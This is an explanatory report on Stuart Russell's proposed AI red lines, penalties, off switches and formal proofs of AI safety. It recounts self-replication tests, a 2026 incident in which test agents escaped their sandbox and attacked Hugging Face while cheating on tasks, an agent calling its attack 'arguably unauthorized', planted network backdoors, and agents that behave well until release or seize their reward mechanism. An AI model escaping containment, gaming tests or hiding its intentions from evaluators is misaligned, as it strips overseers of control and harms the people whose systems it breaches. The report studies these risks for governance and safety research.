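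A regulator could write a clear rule by listing forbidden pathogens and techniques, but the list would also obstruct vaccine researchers. The OECD site's article would forbid giving detailed, actionable help to an "unauthorised user", which implies that some users are authorised. That is sensible, but the developer then has to verify who is asking, and the red line no longer applies to every user and purpose. A person could also split a forbidden question into many innocent ones. Of Russell's examples, this may be the one the public would most readily support and engineers would find hardest to specify.

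### Fines and off switches

Russell wants severe penalties for AI systems that cross a line. He told a London technology festival that such a system should leave the market immediately and that its developer should pay 10 per cent of annual revenue (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). "It puts the existential risk on the company," he said. The EU's maximum fine is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned use and 3 per cent for most breaches by providers of general-purpose models.

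Immediate withdrawal is the harsher penalty. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a week and crosses a red line once in 100 million conversations will cross one about ten times a week. A regulator who applied the rule literally would probably have to withdraw it within a day or two of its release. But officials may hesitate to switch off a system once hospitals and businesses depend on it, because doing so also causes harm, and this is a good reason to demand the evidence before release.

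The termination obligation is meant as a backup in case the developer's proof is wrong. In the 2024 talk, Russell proposed a violation detector that nobody can remove, connected to an off switch. For this to work, software must be able to recognise when a red line has been crossed. A detector might be able to detect an agent copying its own parameters to an unknown machine, but detecting defamation would require determining which accusations are true.

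Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem because a company can switch off its own servers but not a copy on somebody else's computer. In his December 2023 statement, Russell proposed that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain termination code that a regulator can activate. But he also wrote that it is "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from such models, and someone who can do that can probably remove the termination code too. To solve this, Russell proposes hardware that will not run unsafe systems. Until such hardware is widespread, the obligation he proposes would in effect ban the open release of any model that might cross a red line. The shutdown signal would also need strong protection, because anyone who stole it could disable every copy at once.

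### Evidence that AI systems have crossed the lines

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. In ten trials each, Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine. The result was less alarming than it sounded because the models' files were easy to access and the researchers had asked for the copies. Russell's red line prohibits self-replication "without permission", so neither model crossed it.

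The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, was a more demanding test. It covered the stages a model would have to complete to spread by itself: acquiring money and computers, obtaining its own parameters, installing a copy and keeping that copy running. The institute gave five models 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had success rates above 60 per cent on its replication tests, compared with about 5 per cent for the best models of 2023. It had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt in real conditions was unlikely to succeed.

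These tests measure what models can do when asked, and the results are old for this field. For computer break-ins, there is now evidence of what models do without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models escaped and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) when the company disclosed the incident.

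OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents also had less excuse than Claude. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. OpenAI's models crossed the red line by either reading of it. In September, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported another case, in which a swarm of agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved.

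Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A penalty can deter violations only if somebody detects them, and Anthropic had to detect its own. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems and, according to OpenAI, disclosed it three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

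All of this happened in testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. That may well be true, but those safeguards are classifiers and monitoring around the model. Russell and his co-authors want companies to go well beyond output filters, and they would not be satisfied with a model that behaves well only because of outside safeguards.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Its AI Office has had the power to impose fines since 2 August. But the AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over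 lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test.

No article of the Act directly forbids AI systems from breaking into computers, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. A behavioural red line would make the violation easier to prove, but it would help in these cases only if it also applied before release.

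### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Chinese and Western scientists, including Russell, agreed on a list of red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. The Beijing statement covers self-replication and self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these. Some of its wording is stricter than Russell's. For example, its red line on cyberattacks is that no AI system should "be able to" carry out a seriously damaging one autonomously, so a model could violate it by having that ability, even if it never used it.

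In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Russell, Norvig, eleven former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has also signed. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, which helps to explain its broad support. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later closed-door session at the seventh Athens Roundtable, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify which risks are unacceptable.

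Governments have done more individually than jointly to set limits on AI behaviour. The existing rule closest in form to Russell's may be Chinese. According to the OECD site's article, providers of generative AI in China must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and names a prohibited behaviour, but its purpose is largely censorship, and regulators accept sample tests as evidence. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier models should not cross without effective safeguards. But two days after the launch of the Global Call, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected international control of AI.

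The US has since talked to China directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without saying what these were, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported the US Treasury secretary's claim that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Such an agreement would be a usage red line, like the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline,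 governments had no international agreement on behavioural red lines.

### Superintelligence

Some critics object that these lists leave out the greatest danger, which is building superintelligence at all. A system far more capable than people might gain control by persuading people, making money legally and becoming too useful to switch off, without copying itself or breaking into anything.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines reply that they have not settled the list. Scientists and diplomats would have to define the lines, so a government could propose one on superintelligence. They also describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree, and therefore the most practical place to start. In Faggella's podcast episode *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell similarly suggests beginning diplomacy with principles that everyone accepts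 and moving on to harder matters later. This is a reasonable way to get an agreement, but the agreement may well leave out superintelligence.

Russell's stronger answer is the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that a system would never replicate itself without permission or break into computers, nobody could now release an opaque superintelligence, even if no rule mentioned superintelligence. But that duty would apply only at release, and the model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

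## What it would take to prove an AI system safe

A formal proof of safety starts from a mathematical model of an AI system and its surroundings, and from a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. The proof shows that the modelled system meets the specification for every permitted input. Provably safe AI is AI designed so that its developers can supply such a proof. The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. If the model of a warehouse robot assumes loads of up to 20 kilograms and somebody hands the robot 30, the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

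Passing tests does not prove that an AI system is safe. Russell gave the Senate an extreme example. A company that trains a neural network for a client can plant an undetectable backdoor, so that a specially altered input produces whatever output the company wants. Such a network could pass every test the client runs.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Russell accepts this approach, which can combine proofs with tests and engineering analysis. The World Economic Forum article he co-wrote calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software but allows other approaches. The 2024 *Science* paper he co-wrote, excerpted in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, also supports safety cases, because nobody can treat powerful new systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". Russell told the Senate that governments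 could make provable safety compulsory "eventually", once researchers have developed it. Until then, a developer would need evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, but that evidence would not have to be a formal proof.

### Four lines of research

Russell's 2023 testimony lists four kinds of research that could lead to AI that is safe by design.

- Learning human preferences. This includes RLHF, constitutional AI (in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles) and assistance games, the approach Russell favours. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine does best by asking, observing and accepting correction.
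- Formal oracles. These systems may reason only by steps that logic or probability theory guarantees to be sound. Russell says they therefore cannot deceive or give incorrect answers, which is too strong, since sound reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion.
- Well-founded AI. Developers build the system from parts with precise meanings and work out the behaviour of the whole from them. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell says the aim is to understand rigorously what a system knows, what it wants and what it will do. His main tool is probabilistic programming, which expresses uncertain knowledge as readable programs.
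- Formal methods. Computer scientists already know how to prove that some programs and chips meet their specifications. In 2023 few of them worked on AI, and Russell wanted that to change.

Russell admitted in a footnote that assistance games were far from ready to serve as a template for commercial systems. One obstacle is that even unlimited data about a person's choices usually fits several accounts of what the person wants. Someone who never orders dessert may dislike sugar or be resisting it. A developer could therefore prove that a machine serves the preferences it has inferred, even if the person doesn't hold those preferences.

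### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024), which Russell wrote with sixteen co-authors, brings several of these ideas together in a framework with three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier then establishes, with a stated degree of assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

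Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid. The specification might forbid any plan that overloads a power line. The world model would cover the grid's physics and a wide range of possible demand, and the verifier would check each plan before it took effect. The AI system could be an opaque neural network, because the verifier examines its plans. The framework is more permissive than well-founded AI in this respect.

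It is also more permissive about proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing gets 1, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure gets 9, and a proof short enough for people to read gets 10. They want at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much of the system's range of behaviour it has not covered. They grade world models from 0 to 5, and a black-box simulator trained on data gets 1.

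A perfect verifier cannot make up for a poor world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a valid proof will meet its specification over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a million and a million steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent. To reduce the risk to Russell's one in 100 million a year, for a system that takes a million steps a year, *ε* would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup system that can take over. A backup is needed because simply switching off the controller would be dangerous in a self-driving car, for example.

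### A program that carries its own proof

A very small program shows what a complete proof involves. The program fills 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99, with zeros. It sets a counter *i* to 0. As long as *i* is less than 100, it writes a zero to cell *i* and adds one to *i*. The specification is that it never writes to any other cell, and the proof runs:

1. The counter starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative.
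2. The program checks that *i* is less than 100 before every write.
3. So every write goes to a cell from 0 to 99.

The supplier sends this proof along with the program. Before running the program, the receiving machine works out from its instructions what must be true at each write, and checks that the proof establishes it. If someone has changed "less than 100" to "at most 100", the proof fails for cell 100 and the machine does not run the program. The check works even if the supplier is untrustworthy, and the machine does not have to find a proof itself. George Necula published this technique, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines long.

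Even this proof assumes that the chip does what its instructions specify. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip, so a program that provably never writes outside its own memory can still change another program's memory.

Now suppose that the specification is "never replicates itself" and the program is an agent built on a large neural network. Most of the steps fail:

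- Writing the specification. An exact copy of the model's parameters is easy to define. But the agent could also send out a compressed version, or train another model to imitate it, and it isn't obvious how close an imitation has to be to count as a copy.
- Modelling the agent. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Nor can engineers simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, because the result would no longer apply to the real model.
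- Modelling the surroundings. An email might lead to a copy if it persuades an engineer to install one, so the world model has to include the engineer.
- Finding the proof. The memory proof depends on one simple fact about the counter that stays true in every round. Nobody knows of a comparable fact about a large network that would rule out copying.

Only the last step, checking the proof, would be as easy as before.

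Developers could prove something narrower. They could store the parameters where the agent cannot read them and make all its communications pass through a small gateway program. They could then prove that the gateway never sends data to an unapproved address. This proof would be about ordinary code and would hold whatever the neural network outputs. The gateway would block one route to replication, but the agent might still persuade an employee to copy the parameters.

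### Machines that refuse unproven software

Russell wants chips to enforce such rules. Today's computers run any program unless it is known to be malicious, and he told the Senate that they should instead "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". At first, the hardware could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers do. A signature identifies only who made the software, so someone has to decide which producers to authorise. In the long run, Russell wants each program to carry a proof of its safety, which he thinks would make restrictive licensing authorities unnecessary. He called the switch "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users".

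Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories, which would all require proof before acting. They also expect that the powerful programs people run will generally not be neural networks. AI systems would discover useful methods by training networks, and other AI systems would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs attached. In their view this need not reduce performance, because networks are uniquely good at learning but not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-built or extracted software can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best.

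Checking neural networks in hardware poses a more basic problem. An AI chip mostly runs short programs that multiply and add, and the network's parameters are data for those programs. A program could come with a valid proof that it stays within its own memory and still run a network that gives advice on bioweapons. To prevent this, the hardware would have to require a proof about the network's behaviour, which developers cannot supply.

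Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, and it would apply to a formal description of the machine, not the physical machine itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system without a known proof is unsafe.

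### Limits on what anyone can prove

Some critics argue that proving AI safe is mathematically impossible. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever replicate itself. If such a checker existed, we could take any program that makes no copies and add an instruction to copy itself when it finishes. The new program would replicate if and only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell us whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable and cites incomputability as one of several reasons.

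However, this rules out only a procedure that works for every program. The memory-filling program is easy to prove safe, and developers can write others that are too. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes the problem easier still, because the machine can reject any program without a proof, although it will then reject some safe programs.

A newer paper by Panigrahy and Sharan, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, shows that, under its strict definitions, a system cannot combine three properties: never making a false claim, being trusted never to make one, and always matching human ability. A formal oracle would presumably have to decline some questions that people can answer, so this caution would make it less useful but no less safe.

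The practical objection is harder to answer. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a design with a proof of safety would need an infeasible amount of computing power. Nobody has shown that a feasible amount would be enough for today's large networks.

### Modelling the world

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers prove things about symbols, not the world. NASA engineers used formal verification only to rule out certain bugs in software for the Perseverance Mars lander, not to prove anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

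Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser that provably makes nothing harmful. He thinks the proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework, answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is right. If a system is safe at any temperature below 50 degrees, the model only needs to predict correctly that the temperature will stay below 50. Similarly, biologists don't need to simulate a whole body to show that a virus cannot infect people. They could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in, though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

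Ammann is right that a cautious model needs much less detail than Dickson demands. But her test still depends on accurate predictions of how proteins interact, and it covers only infection, not other harms a DNA sequence could cause. One critic commenting on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that such useful approximations are feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest proving that a synthesiser never makes the sequence of any pathogen on a fixed list, which would be far easier. That proof needs no model of the human body, but it offers no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

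Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This seems workable for a chip, but it adds more assumptions to check.

She considers it intractable to formally specify chatbots' safety because language is so open-ended, and she recommends the framework for systems such as power grids and supply chains. That leaves Russell without a way to fully prove the safety of the systems that prompted his testimony.

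### Does the standard amount to a ban?

A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked whether, for AI able to exploit human psychology, the proposal comes down to "don't build such AIs". It would if regulators demanded a formal proof that a large language model will never cross any red line. Russell accepts that consequence, but he is also willing to consider safety cases. With a safety case, a developer might persuade a regulator that a model in a well-built container cannot copy itself, without proving anything about the model. No container can stop a chatbot from defaming someone in an answer, so a red line against defamation would still ban chatbots in practice.

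Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proving safety on developers only above certain thresholds of risk or capability. In his testimony, Russell applied his basic requirements to all AI systems. The narrower rule is easier to defend because it requires the most expensive evidence only for the systems that could do the most damage.

### Agents that can recognise a test

Russell has explicitly supported a ban on one kind of AI system. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper he co-wrote, considers agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. If developers train such an agent to maximise a reward that people control, the agent could get more reward by taking over the reward mechanism and preventing anyone from interfering.

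Testing whether an agent would escape human control is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance to do so. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until its release. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that an agent might simply behave well until a date by which it expects to be in use. Michael Cohen told the podcast host Jakub Kraus that researchers could publish hundreds of papers on tricks that fool current agents, and none would be relevant to an agent that sees through them.

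Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This is stricter than Russell's Senate proposals, because developers could not get permission by passing a test and the rule applies before the agent exists. Cohen and colleagues would relax the rule once researchers can verify that such agents are safe.

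He has also designed an agent with less reason to seize control. It works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. It could not trade or send emails, which would make it much less attractive to businesses.

The ban's scope has become less clear. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as hybrids that owed their strength to imitating human text, with only weak reinforcement learning on top. Companies have since used far more reinforcement learning, and their models carry out long projects. Whether the ban would now cover these models depends on how a regulator measures planning ability.

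### Cheap proofs, mostly about ordinary code

Since 2025, AI has made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because their mistakes do little harm: the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) reports on a benchmark in which models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks in the language Lean, 44 per cent in Verus and 82 per cent in Dafny. On the simpler task of verifying Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

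All of these proofs concern ordinary code. People had already verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort". Easier proofs could make it possible to verify more such software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets for verification, and warns that even these take considerable resources.

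Proofs about neural networks are far more limited. According to Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, researchers can verify certain properties of networks with up to about a million neurons in specialised cases. A typical proof shows that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter how the network classifies it. Such a proof would rule out some of the altered photographs Russell warned about, but only for the images researchers have checked.

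Dickson expected AI to help find proofs and thought modelling and specification would be harder. So far that looks right. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and would not let AI write the proof checker. Without human control of the specification, an AI system could produce a valid proof of an irrelevant property.

Easy verification of ordinary code could still make containers for AI much stronger. It might have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking out of their test environment in July 2026, if they got out through a software flaw. It would not have prevented Anthropic's three incidents, in which Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Even a valid proof of containment could have relied on the false assumption that there was no connection.
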